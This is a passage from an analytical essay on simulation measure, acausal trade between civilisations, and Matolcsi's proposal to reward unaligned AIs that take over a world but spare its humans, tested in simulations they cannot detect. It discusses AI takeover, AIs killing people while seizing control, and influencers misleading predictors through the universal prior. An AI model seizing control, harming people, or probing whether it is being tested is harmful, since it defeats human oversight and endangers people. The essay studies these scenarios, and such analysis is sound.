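The total came to 1 because the addresses are prefix-free, meaning that no complete address is the beginning of another. They have to be, because a machine that reads an address one bit at a time must be able to detect where it ends. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 can all be addresses in the same system, but 01 cannot be added, because the machine would stop after reading the 0.

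Now toss a fair coin again and again, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The chance that the results begin with a particular address of a bits is 2^(−a). They can't begin with two different addresses, since one would then have to be the beginning of the other. The chances are therefore chances of mutually exclusive events, and they add up to at most 1:

sum of 2^(−a) over all addresses ≤ 1.

Multiplying by the universe's own weight, 2^(−u), gives the total for everyone who lives there. All the copies that anyone ever runs in a universe have a combined weight of at most 2^(−u), even if there are infinitely many of them. (Longer programs may compute the same universe, and including them raises the ceiling by some factor, but the factor doesn't depend on how many copies anyone runs.)

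The table compares one copy in a universe that takes 50 bits to describe with growing numbers of copies in a universe that takes 100 bits.

| Number of copies | Universe | Address of each copy | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 bits | 20 bits | 2^−70 |
| One | 100 bits | 40 bits | 2^−140 |
| About a million (2^20) | 100 bits | 40 bits | 2^−120 |
| About a trillion (2^40) | 100 bits | 40 bits | 2^−100 |
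| Any larger number | 100 bits | Some longer than 40 bits | At most 2^−100 |

In the 100-bit universe, doubling the number of copies doubles their combined weight until they fill all the 40-bit addresses. After that, more computers make no difference, and the lone copy in the simpler universe still outweighs all the copies in the 100-bit universe by a factor of 2^30, or just over a billion.

The ceiling helps clarify Wei Dai's disagreement with Wyeth about whether a trillion simulations of our world would outweigh the original. In the version that Wyeth quotes, the programs for the original and for a simulation differ only in their starting conditions and pointers. Suppose both sets of starting conditions are equally long and every pointer takes 60 bits. A trillion simulations with 60-bit pointers together weigh as much as one simulation with a 20-bit pointer, so they outweigh the original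 by about 40 bits, as Dai said. Running more simulations could add at most another 20 bits, because the advantage from numbers can't exceed the length of the original's pointer.

But Wyeth is right if the simulations are all in one place. If a 60-bit address leads to a building and another 40 bits pick out one of the trillion simulations inside, each simulation has a 100-bit address. Together they have no more weight than a single simulation alone in the building. Finney held that copies count, even exact ones, but by this arithmetic they add weight only if they occupy new addresses rather than divide up one that a copy already occupied.

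### How much the ceiling matters

An address of 20 bits is very short. A commenter estimated for Steiner that the observable universe's history contains about 10^247 of the smallest meaningful combinations of place and time, so picking out an arbitrary one takes about 820 bits. If copies in both universes have 820-bit addresses, the lone copy in the 50-bit universe weighs 2^−870. The 100-bit universe can match this with 2^50 copies, or about 10^15, and a civilisation spanning a galaxy might well manage that many. Their combined weight would still be far below the ceiling, which it would reach only at about 10^247 copies.

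Computing power can therefore make up for complicated physics as long as the copies fill only a tiny part of their universe. But the copies' weight depends on the fraction they fill. If an address is just the number of a point in space and time, copies that occupy a billionth of all the points have a billionth of the universe's weight, a loss of about 30 bits. In a universe a trillion times larger, the civilisation would have to run a trillion times as many copies to fill the same fraction, and the loss would be the same. A vast universe with enormous computers has no advantage over a small one if their programs are the same length and the inhabitants control the same share of each.

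A civilisation could also gain weight by choosing shorter addresses for its copies. Moving one copy from a 60-bit address to a 30-bit one multiplies its weight by about a billion, as much as running a billion copies at 60-bit addresses. Christiano's influencers follow this strategy when they transmit from places that are easy to describe. Matolcsi says that in the universal-prior version of the argument, the simulators might run only one simulation, provided it is in a very simple place.

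On this view, influence depends on measure, and computing power is one way to get it. But the simplicity of a universe's laws and starting conditions limits how much measure computing power can provide, and nobody inside the universe can change those laws or conditions.

In a related theory, computing power plays no role, even as a means of gaining measure. Müller (2018), in *Law without law*, starts with an observer's state, written as a string of bits, and doesn't assume that an external world exists. The theory's single postulate is that the probability of your next state depends on how compressible it is, given your earlier ones. Müller proves that observers would then typically seem to live in a simple, computable world governed by probabilistic laws. In one example, a dying woman's son promises to emulate her brain in a simulated paradise. Müller would estimate the chance that she wakes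 up there from how much information it takes to describe that experience given her previous state. The number of computers running the simulation doesn't appear in the formula. Müller presents the theory as a proof of principle, and it is more radical than UDASSA because it treats these probabilities as fundamental.

### What computing power still pays for

A civilisation would also want computers for finding out about others. *If we're in a sim* argues that any simulation of a world like ours would contain information useful to acausal traders: who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade.

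The post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* adds that traders could buy such information from neighbours who ran simulations for entertainment or research. A civilisation with few computers of its own could still learn a lot this way.

A commenter objected that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders would have to rely on statistics from a sample, so each civilisation would be tempted to accept favours from others that had never simulated it and give none in return. Someone replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. But that average may be misleading, because traders who choose their samples by measure will simulate high-measure civilisations very often and low-measure ones hardly ever. Low-measure civilisations therefore have less reason to fear detection.

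The returns on sampling also diminish quickly. With 10,000 sampled civilisations, the estimated share that will trade has a standard error of at most 0.5 percentage points. With a million, the standard error is at most 0.05 points, so a hundred times the computing power makes the estimate only ten times as precise.

Computers in a simple universe could also give outsiders more measure, which they might want. Suppose the inhabitants of the 50-bit universe simulated the whole 100-bit universe at a place with a 30-bit address. A program could then reach the 100-bit universe in 80 bits instead of 100, and everyone in it would have about a million times more measure. They could never achieve this with their own computers, because of the ceiling. Those who cared about their own measure would have a reason to do favours for a civilisation likely to simulate them.

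### The choice of machine and the pull of landmarks

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. If a different machine has a built-in instruction that shortens the 100-bit program to 40 bits and leaves the 50-bit program unchanged, the second universe's ceiling rises to 2^−40 and the lone copy may lose. Wei Dai gave this dependence as one of his main reasons for abandoning UDASSA, in 2007 posts that he later republished in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal distribution. To treat one distribution as the objective measure, you would have to explain why its machine is special, and Dai could not see what such an explanation would look like.

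Finney's defence was that the universal distribution is within a constant factor of any rival, including those based on other machines. Michiel de Jong similarly suggested that the universal prior lets us predict as if there were a global measure, even if none exists. He was writing on the same mailing list, in *Global measure and “one structure, one vote”*, a thread started by Mazer (2001).

This may be good enough for forecasting from a long run of data, but it doesn't help to compare the weights of two universes. The advantage of a 50-bit universe over a 100-bit one is itself a constant factor, so a change of machine can cancel it. More data won't necessarily help, because evidence changes the relative weight of two universes only if they lead you to expect different observations. If both contain someone who has seen exactly what you have seen, the ratio of their weights is still the one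 set by your choice of machine.

The universal distribution also leaves out anything that no program can compute, such as a halting oracle, a device that could tell you whether any given program will ever stop. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, concluded from one of Dai's thought experiments that because the distribution gives such devices probability zero, nobody should make it the foundation of reality without being absolutely certain that they can't exist. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) observes that nobody has proposed an experiment whose result a powerful enough laptop couldn't calculate in principle, given full information about the starting conditions. That is a reason to think our own universe is computable, but it is little evidence about others.

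Dai tried to include more of mathematics by measuring the length of a structure's description in formal set theory. He then had to choose a set theory, and some conceivable structures still didn't fit. He worried that an AI built on UDASSA would never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever evidence it saw.

Another difficulty is that conspicuous places get more weight. A short program can find the hottest place in a universe, so people who live near it have short addresses. Matolcsi quotes a friend who accepts the theory and thought humanity's record-breaking temperatures must have been "a great benefit to our souls". Matolcsi finds it intuitive that simpler universes should have more weight. He calls the same rule for moments within a universe "very wacky", but adopts it because he has no better answer.

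If two people have identical lives but one has an address 10 bits shorter, that person has 1,024 times as much weight under this measure. Someone using it to decide whom to help would cure one headache near the landmark that shortens addresses before curing a thousand elsewhere. A civilisation that wanted more weight might therefore try to build the hottest object in its universe beside its copies instead of adding computers. Its neighbours could try the same, but only one of them can succeed.

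Any measure over infinitely many copies must favour some of them, as defenders of UDASSA can point out, but this doesn't explain why it should favour those near landmarks. We also don't know which landmarks would count, since nobody has found the shortest address of any real observer on any machine. The 20-bit and 40-bit addresses in the table are invented, as is every other such figure in the literature.

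### A fact about the world, or a preference

Dai's other main objection was that an observer's measure is often the wrong basis for a decision. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you win a game. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, and you must guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer, and all 91 of you must give the same answer.

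Across the ten equally likely results there are 100 of you, 91 of them after a 0, so you should think that the die landed on 0 with probability 91/100. But if you answer "no", your family gets the money in nine cases out of ten, and if you answer "yes", in only one. Dai would answer "no". He concludes that what matters is the measure of the outcomes you care about, not your own measure.

A commenter replied that both numbers can be right. The family gets paid once however many copies of you there are, so 0.91 can be a correct probability even if it isn't the one to bet with. Changing the prize supports this reply. If the scientist instead gave a treat to every copy that guessed correctly, "yes" would earn 91 treats in one case out of ten and "no" would earn one treat in each of the other nine, so the copies would do about ten times better by answering "yes". The example shows that the right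 bet depends on what you value, as in Matolcsi's version of Sleeping Beauty with chocolate, but it doesn't show that observers have no measure.

Dai went further and suggested that the measure of an outcome could simply express how much you care about it. There would then be no correct reference machine, because different people may care about different things. He had already raised the question in *relevance of the real measure* (Dai, 2001), using the example of two deterministic universes with identical histories until an experiment gives result "a" in universe A and "b" in universe B. A has measure 0.9 and B has 0.1. Before the experiment, someone offers you an even bet of 10 dollars on "a".

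The standard answer is that you should accept, since the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8 dollars. Whatever the measure is, though, the bettor in A gains 10 dollars and the bettor in B loses 10. Someone who cares nine times as much about B as about A would value the bet at minus 8 dollars and refuse it. The two can agree about everything that happens in both universes. If measure is a fact, one of them is making a mistake that no observation could reveal.

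The view that measure is a preference has a serious problem. We expect gravity to work tomorrow, and someone who steps off a roof because they care only about worlds where gravity stops seems to be wrong about something. If measure is only a matter of what we care about, that person just has unusual tastes. A defender could say that we do care about lawful worlds and can't help planning for them, but this gives up the ordinary idea that some predictions are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. Anyone who thinks measure is objective, however, has to explain what makes it so, and nobody has answered Dai's question about the machine.

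For a civilisation seeking influence, it may not matter whose measure is right. To manipulate a forecast, it has to carry weight in the prior that the forecaster uses, and to trade, it has to live in a world that its partner cares about. In either case, a high objective measure would not help with someone who used a different measure.

### Trading on a disagreement about measure

Parties who use different measures can make deals that both regard as profitable. Suppose civilisations of two types, X and Y, arise in each of two universes, A and B, and each type values resources in proportion to the measure it assigns to the universe containing them. X assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, while Y assigns 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B. They adopt a policy that Y gives X one unit of resources in A, and X gives Y one unit in B.

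By its own measure, X gains 0.8 and loses 0.2, a net gain of 0.6. By Y's measure, Y gains 0.7 and loses 0.3, a net gain of 0.4. But the policy creates nothing, since it only changes who owns one unit in each universe. If there is a correct measure, one side's net gain by that measure is the other side's net loss. If X's measure is the correct one, Y has given away 0.8 to get 0.2.

If measure is a preference, neither side loses, because X cares more about what happens in A, Y cares more about what happens in B, and each gets more of what it wants, like the time-lover and the space-lover. Whether the exchange is a fair trade or a swindle therefore depends entirely on whether measure is a fact. Two people who disagree about the future price of oil can make a similar bet and eventually learn the price, but X and Y never learn the measure.

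A third party could profit without any view about the correct measure. X would pay up to four units in B for one unit in A, while Y would sell a unit in A for anything above 0.43 units in B. Suppose a civilisation of type Z, also present in both universes, buys the unit from Y for half a unit in B and sells it to X for three, terms that both accept. Z ends up with 2.5 more units in B and no fewer in A, which is a gain on any measure that gives B some weight. X and Y could have kept those 2.5 units between them by dealing directly, so Z's profit depends on modelling them better than they model each other. A civilisation with a lot of computing power could have an advantage here that its measure doesn't limit.

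A party with inconsistent prices is in more danger than one with unusual prices. A civilisation might use one reference machine for some decisions and another for the rest. On the first machine, a unit in A is worth two in B, so the civilisation gives up one unit in B for 0.6 in A. On the second, a unit in B is worth two in A, so it gives up the 0.6 units in A for 0.36 in B. It approved both exchanges, yet it now has about a third of what it started with. A civilisation that chooses its reference machine at random, as Xu suggested for protection against influencers, would have to choose once and keep that machine to avoid this.

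Even a consistent party can attract partners who look for its particular bias. Suppose a civilisation's reference machine gives some distant universe a description 30 bits shorter than that of its own universe, although most other machines make the two about equal. The civilisation will value one unit there as much as a billion units at home. The distant universe's inhabitants can seek out partners with this bias, without having to change anyone's mind, and ask for a great deal in return for very little. Christiano's influencers similarly concentrate on predictors whose machines make their universe simple. The civilisation could refuse if it came to regard the 30 bits as an accident of its programming language, but if it decided that the bits reflected what it cares about, it would have no reason to object to the terms.

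## How isolated civilisations could learn what others want

A civilisation can only seek out partners with a useful bias if it knows something about them. Before trading, it needs reason to believe that the partner exists and that the partner's conduct depends on its own, as well as some idea of what the partner values. Matolcsi's oracle needs similar beliefs about its simulators before anyone can sway it.

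An acausal trade succeeds only if several uncertain conditions all hold, so its chance of success can be small. Suppose a civilisation puts the chance that its partner exists at 50 per cent, the chance that it has guessed the partner's wishes correctly at 10 per cent, and the chance that the partner's conduct depends on its own at 10 per cent. If these are independent, the trade succeeds one time in 200, so the civilisation gains on average only if what it gets back is worth more than 200 times what it gives up. Better information could greatly improve these odds. A civilisation might get it by simulating others, working out what civilisations are usually like, or proving things about how others would act.

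### Simulating the other party

Scott Alexander's half-joking April Fools' Day blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes the most direct method. Two players of the prisoner's dilemma sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each thinks of a deal, checks in the simulation that the other would accept it and stick to it, and then cooperates without needing to trust the other.

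But each player's actions depend on its simulation of the other, so if A simulates B, it must also simulate B's simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) describes the same hierarchy for whole universes, since an accurately simulated species would eventually build a computer and want to simulate a universe too.

Two ordinary computers, A and B, can't both complete a perfect simulation of each other. If A's calculation includes every step of B's and at least one more, it is longer than B's. By the same reasoning, B's must be longer than A's, which is a contradiction. Bigger machines or more time would not help, so at least one party has to work with less than a complete copy.

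Research on computer programs suggests a solution. In an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Each program chooses between giving its own player 1 point and giving the other player 3. The earliest solution to these games is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Even an extra space in the code prevents cooperation, so the players need to agree on the exact text beforehand, which civilisations that have never met cannot do. Relying on superficial signs of friendliness is no safer. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

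Programs that respond to each other's behaviour are more robust. In Oesterheld's design, a program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two such programs play each other, one of the simulated runs eventually cooperates without starting another simulation, and every run above it copies that cooperation. The chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The drawback is that, with ε at 0.05, the program also cooperates 5 per cent of the time with an opponent that always defects.

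This removes the regress but not the need for information, because isolated civilisations can't read each other's code.

### Heinen's critique of Alexander

Alexander extends the idea from two brains to whole universes. In his account, superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, come to control many universes. Each works out what the simplest other universes contain. They find it more efficient to merge their values than to negotiate each favour, so they form a pact in which every member adopts an average of everyone's values.

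In *Universes Out of Sync*, Heinen (2022) argues that such trade is impossible whether or not the simulations are perfect. A perfect simulation would be qualitatively identical to a real universe, so Heinen counts it as one. Since Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, Heinen concludes that an AI couldn't observe its own perfect simulation, and so couldn't use it to trade.

This doesn't follow. Alexander assumes that the universes have no causal connection, but the simulation runs on the AI's own computer. The AI can therefore observe an exact copy of something in another universe without any causal connection to the original. Heinen adds that observing the simulation would make the AI diverge from its original behaviour. That is true, but the partner is supposed to predict how the AI behaves after looking. This is difficult because of the regress, which would have given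 Heinen a better argument against perfect simulation.

Heinen argues that small errors in an imperfect simulation would grow until it no longer matched the universe, and that nobody could detect the mismatch. A simple AI would also fall behind a more complex one it was simulating. The pact would therefore need a limit on its members' complexity, which they couldn't agree on unless they could already trade.

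These are good objections to Alexander's claim that superintelligences could determine exactly what other universes contain at every moment. But trade requires only a reasonable prediction of whether the partner's policy is to return favours, not matching histories. In Lewis's game, a match only slightly better than chance was enough for evidential reasoning to favour cooperating. Falling behind doesn't matter either, because separate universes have no common clock. Alexander's pact relies on an estimate of "the most likely distribution of superintelligences" in other universes, which small errors wouldn't ruin.

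Heinen also objects that we don't understand consciousness well enough to assume that everything is mathematical. This counts against Alexander's multiverse, but trade could also happen between distant regions of an ordinary infinite universe.

Heinen's critique is therefore a good objection to perfect knowledge of other universes, but not to trade based on estimates. A weaker part of Alexander's account is his claim that joining the pact is always better for a superintelligence, even on selfish grounds. If the others would join regardless of what it did, it could serve its present values better by staying out. It has a selfish reason to join only if what they do depends on what it does.

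### Simulations made for other purposes

Civilisations could estimate what others want from simulations made for purposes other than trade. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026), Tom Davidson argued that traders could buy information from neighbours who simulate worlds for entertainment. He thinks our world is exactly what a trader would want to simulate, because it is almost able to lock in deals.

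One commenter pointed out that people produce far more information useful to others than they sell. The information might also come too late, after the traders had committed themselves or used up most of their resources.

Selecting histories for entertainment would also distort the sample. A commenter imagined producers running an event ten times and keeping the most entertaining version. If leaders betray their allies in 10 per cent of runs, and the producers keep a betrayal whenever they get one, about 65 per cent of the histories they keep will contain a betrayal. Buying more of these histories would only make a trader more confident in the wrong figure. The trader would need the discarded runs, or an accurate account of how the producers chose, to correct it.

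Someone in the discussion of Davidson's post suggested rewarding a simulated civilisation only if it rewards the civilisations it simulates, to deter civilisations from accepting favours and giving none. You could insert your own universe into its simulations, so that it would have to decide how to treat you. This would directly test whether the civilisation returns favours, but you would have to simulate yourself in enough detail for it to judge you. The test would influence the original civilisation's behaviour only if that civilisation expected someone to run such a test.

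Another commenter objected that we have no settled decision theory from which to derive acausal trade. Someone replied that simulation could allow trade even with causal decision theorists. A causal decision theorist who may be in a simulation has a causal reason to please the simulators, because they can observe its behaviour and reward it.

### Metacosmology and the agnostic objection

A civilisation might be able to work out what other histories usually contain without simulating them. Metacosmology, the study of which universes, minds and values are likely, aims to do this. *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* proposes that the field also cover what resources civilisations have and how they develop, and use all this to work out which specific simulation hypotheses are likely.

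Kosoy warns that this knowledge could harm humans as well as make predictors vulnerable to simulators, and that we would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. In principle, metacosmology could also help us give an AI an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but Kosoy thinks this might be very difficult.

The field has no results yet. One starting point is the goals that almost any powerful being would have. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, suggested self-preservation, preserving one's values and acquiring resources, but was very unsure what follows from them. For instance, a being might have become powerful only because earlier versions of it let their values change.

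Traders need to know what others ultimately value, which they can't infer from the goals that all powerful beings share. Energy in our universe, for example, is useless as a means to a distant partner who can never reach it. The partner will care how we use that energy only if it wants something done here for its own sake, or if we give the energy to an agent that shares its values.

Evolution might provide some clues about what other civilisations want, since species that raise young or live in groups may tend to value certain things. But Wei Dai, replying to Critch, suggested that many potential partners could be AIs that other civilisations created by accident, with values nobody intended. Knowing how their makers evolved might not help much in predicting what such AIs want.

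Some commenters on *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* went further in doubting that simulators' wishes can be guessed. They objected that simulators who would reward an act are no more likely than simulators who would punish it, so the two possibilities cancel out. One suggested that Matolcsi's oracle might be in a simulation run by humans who had won the war and wanted to counteract the aliens' influence. Another argued that a well-defined distribution of values may not even exist.

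Matolcsi is right that uncertainty doesn't make two probabilities equal. But slight information is enough to act on only when the stakes are high, whereas he thinks any information at all is enough for his argument. Suppose an act loses you 1 unit, and simulators will add 1,000 units if they like it or take away 1,000 if they don't. If 50.1 per cent like it and 49.9 per cent don't, you can expect to gain 2 units from them, so the act is worthwhile. At 50.01 and 49.99 per cent, you can expect only 0.2 units, so it isn't. With differences this small, a minor mistake in metacosmology could also reverse the answer.

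Matolcsi also pointed out to the agnostics that every simulator would want us to hand power to an AI that serves simulators' values, but that AI would still have to work out what those values are. If nobody can infer them, the AI can't either, and the simulators gain nothing if it is in charge. The reply therefore works against someone who merely doesn't know what simulators want, but not against someone who thinks it impossible to find out.

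### Critch's case for proof

Critch thinks that most stories about acausal trade give simulation too large a role. His argument in *Acausal normalcy* goes roughly as follows:

1. Two civilisations can reach an agreement by writing out arguments or proofs about each other. This takes much less computing power than simulation, and the arguments can refer to each other without an endless regress.
2. Trading with one partner at a time is inefficient. A civilisation does better to work out what potential partners value overall and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once.
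3. These civilisations also form a kind of society, with norms about what to value and tolerate. Each has some influence over the norms, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.
4. What is common becomes a natural thing to agree on, and what civilisations agree on becomes more common. This favours norms that many of them can work out for themselves.
5. A civilisation should therefore pay more attention to widely shared norms than to unusual bargains with particular partners.

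*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) provides some mathematical support for the first step. It describes agents that try to prove things about each other's behaviour. These agents can cooperate even when their code differs, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Critch gave a simpler method in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023), using a lemma by James Payor. Let x be the statement "everyone cooperates", and let □x mean that x can be proved. Each party agrees to cooperate if it can prove that □x implies x, or in other words, that a proof of everyone's cooperation would mean that everyone really does cooperate. Together, the parties' rules amount to □(□x → x) → x. The proof that they all cooperate is short:

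1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well.
2. A proof of x could therefore be turned into a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. The parties' rules say that □(□x → x) → x. Combining this with line 2 gives □x → x.
4. Line 3 is a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the parties' rules, x is true, and everyone cooperates.

The argument doesn't require anyone to simulate anyone else, and it involves nothing more nested than a proof about a proof. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for the older method, which relies on Löb's theorem.

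But the proof assumes that every party follows the rule, and an isolated civilisation can't read its partner's code to check. The lemma shows that parties can make their conduct depend on each other's without a regress, but a civilisation can't use it to find out whether its partner exists, what that partner values or which rule it follows.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that agreements based on Löb's theorem are very sensitive to the strength of each party's logical system. Two parties might fail to cooperate because they use different systems, even if both have high confidence in both systems. The post describes Payor's lemma as more promising for reasoning with probabilities, which civilisations would have to do.

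One commenter doubted that simulation would ever become completely worthless. Each method probably has diminishing returns, so a civilisation would use both. The simulator could avoid the regress by reusing results from earlier simulations instead of running the inner ones. Believing that someone is running simulations could also influence causal decision theorists.

I think this reply is right that some simulation is needed, though this is compatible with Critch's claim that proof takes less computation. A general argument can cover millions of civilisations at once, but some facts about a civilisation depend on accidents of its history. For example, there may be no quicker way to learn which faction gains control of a civilisation's AI than to simulate its history.

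### Norms that strangers could guess

A civilisation that serves widely shared values needs to know less, because it doesn't have to identify any particular partner. This approach can also produce more value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a stylised example in which people each get a utility of 1 if they all fund things only they value, but 1,000 if they all fund something everyone values.

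Critch expects many shared norms to involve respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's borders. One such norm he gives is that someone you let influence your beliefs should give you true and helpful ones. Christiano's influencers break this norm when they mislead people who rely on the universal prior.

Wei Dai asked why we should expect shared norms rather than a merger of everyone's values, as in Alexander's pact. Critch answered that civilisations would need norms before they could merge, because they would have to agree on how to combine their values and what to do about a member that had exaggerated its preferences to get more than its share. This is a good reason to think some norms would have to come first, but it doesn't identify them.

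Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, tries to show how strangers could work out the same norms. He starts from an idea associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other, they will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch applies this to morality by imagining a vast and varied population of civilisations, each asked whether something is good or bad. Each tries to give the most common answer, and knows that the others are trying to do the same.

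Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines as taking resources without permission in a way that upsets expectations about who controls them. Any complex society needs some of these expectations to be stable, so it is easy to argue that stealing is bad, whereas arguing that it is good requires much more contrived circumstances. Different minds can notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, so they converge on the view that stealing is bad. Critch adds that the norm works between groups, and between groups of groups, which helps larger societies to form.

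This argument is about which answer civilisations would recognise as the common one, and Critch stresses that they might not endorse it or act on it. In one of his examples, 99 per cent of the population follows no norm about some behaviour and 1 per cent considers it good, yet everyone could still converge on "good" as the answer. A trader needs to know what its partner will do, and knowing the common answer may not be enough to predict that. The simple argument can also mislead. Critch imagines that 10 per cent answer "good" and 20 per cent answer "bad" for reasons that are easy to understand, while the other 70 per cent answer "good" for a reason too difficult for us to follow, so we might wrongly guess "bad".

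One commenter questioned whether stealing would be an important moral issue in every civilisation. The commenter routinely shuts down AI coding agents and takes back their resources, and imagined a civilisation of countless agents serving one superintelligence. Such a civilisation might consider asking permission a waste of resources, or might never think about it. Critch replied that he had chosen stealing because persistent agents tend to need boundaries, not because humans find it important. However, a civilisation with a single set of values may need few internal boundaries.

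Another commenter asked about stealing from civilisations we have no causal connection with. Critch expects the notion of causation relevant to morality to eventually cover these cases too, so that they won't need separate treatment. But his argument for the norm depends on the harm theft does to the society where it happens. Influencers who mislead a predictor in another universe don't disrupt their own society, and their victims can't retaliate. The commenter hoped that civilisations would apply the norms they learned from dealing with neighbours to civilisations they can never reach. This seems more likely where many independent powers had to learn to live together than where one power took over early and never needed to.

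## What a trade would have to pay

A civilisation that knows what a distant partner wants must still offer enough to make the favour worth doing. The most fully argued attempt to work out how much to offer is *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). Matolcsi proposed that civilisations that succeed in building a safe superintelligence should compensate AIs that seize control elsewhere for leaving their makers alive. The idea goes back to Nelson and Bostrom, but Matolcsi added terms that others could check.

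### Ten planets for one

The successful civilisation spreads through a large part of its universe. It then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are detailed enough that an AI barely capable of taking over cannot tell them from reality. When an AI takes over in one of them, the simulators watch what it does.

To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and without trying to find out. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe, to use as it likes as long as it tortures no one. If it doesn't, they stop it and at most give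 it a server to run on.

An AI that takes over in base reality faces the same choice with the same information. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. If it spares the humans, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. Once it has rewritten its code to commit itself to sparing them, it is free to conquer the rest of the universe. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that no one is simulating it, but it will still be bound by the commitment.

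Matolcsi also proposed how many planets to give an AI for different behaviour. He would give the full ten for leaving humans alone, and fewer in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would give two for preserving some free human population, or for killing everyone but running copies of their brains in a virtual world. Improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to could earn up to ten more. The AI only has to predict roughly what the simulators would reward, which resembles the problem it faced in training. It doesn't have to work out what humans value most deeply.

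Matolcsi says the plan involves no trick, despite the post's title. Under the plan, people in lucky worlds give up resources so that people in unlucky ones survive, and he considers this a concrete version of acausal trade.

### The price

Let q be the measure of the worlds whose inhabitants pay, and 1 − q the measure of the worlds where an AI takes over, leaving out all other worlds. Let C be what it costs the AI to spare its humans in each world it controls, and B the total that each paying world hands over. Suppose the AI values resources linearly, so that two planets are worth exactly twice as much to it as one. A policy of sparing humans then loses it C in worlds of measure 1 − q and gains it B in worlds of measure q. The policy is worthwhile if qB is greater than (1 − q)C, or

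B > C(1 − q)/q.

If the two kinds of world are equally common, the payers only have to offer slightly more than the AI gives up, so ten planets for one is generous. If the payers' worlds have a measure of 1/1,000 and the AI gives up one planet to spare the humans, the rewards must total more than 1 × 0.999/0.001, or 999 planets. One reward of ten planets is far too little, but a hundred such rewards are just enough. Those 1,000 planets would be a tiny share of the resources of a civilisation with billions of galaxies.

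The payers always lose resources by this exchange, because they give up qB to save (1 − q)C and the AI accepts only if qB is larger. At the break-even point, 999 planets in one world out of a thousand have the same measure as one planet in each of the other 999. Payers who only wanted more happy people could settle their own 999 planets and do at least as well. Oliver Habryka, a commenter, objected that anyone who wanted more worlds in which Earth survives could recreate Earth in their own world.

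Those offering planets to the AI therefore have to value resources differently from it. Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness and could use every extra planet to increase it. But he also cares about whether an AI kills his friends and their children, and as far as that concern goes, a few distant planets matter very little. This is the same kind of difference that let the time-lover and the space-lover trade.

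The AI safety researcher Nate Soares doubted that the survivors would see it this way. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the survivors would want to keep everything. Matolcsi replied that the survivors need not all agree, because a minority who wanted to save people elsewhere could use their own share to do it.

### Many small payments or one large one

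Only the total payment B appears in the inequality. If the payers run n simulations and give b planets in each, then B = nb. A million payments of ten planets are therefore worth the same as one payment of ten million planets, and the payers gain nothing by running more simulations without raising the total.

Soares illustrated this with an extreme case. Suppose humans survive in one branch in a billion and each surviving civilisation simulates the AI a trillion times. Simulated AIs then outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. Yet if the humans asked the AI to give up its whole universe, it should refuse, because everything the survivors own is only a billionth of what it would lose. Soares at first thought the proposal asked for that much. When Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that it asked for only one planet, Soares agreed that the offer could be worth accepting, but still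 thought the simulations added nothing to the case for accepting it.

An AI that reasons from its chance of being in a simulation reaches the same answer, provided it multiplies that chance by what it stands to gain. If q is 1/1,000 and each paying world runs a hundred simulations, there are 100 simulated AIs for every 999 real ones. The AI then has a 9.1 per cent chance of gaining ten planets and a 90.9 per cent chance of losing one. Its expected gain of 0.910 planets barely exceeds its expected loss of 0.909, so it only just accepts, as the inequality requires.

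Matolcsi would run so many simulations for the sake of AIs that don't calculate in this way. He thinks the first AI to take over may be no more consistent than a human being, and might dismiss the idea that it is in a simulation if the chance is only 9 per cent. To persuade an AI that acts on whatever is most likely, the payers would need at least 1,000 simulations in each paying world. Matolcsi expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the rewards, so he sees no reason not to spread the same total reward over many of them.

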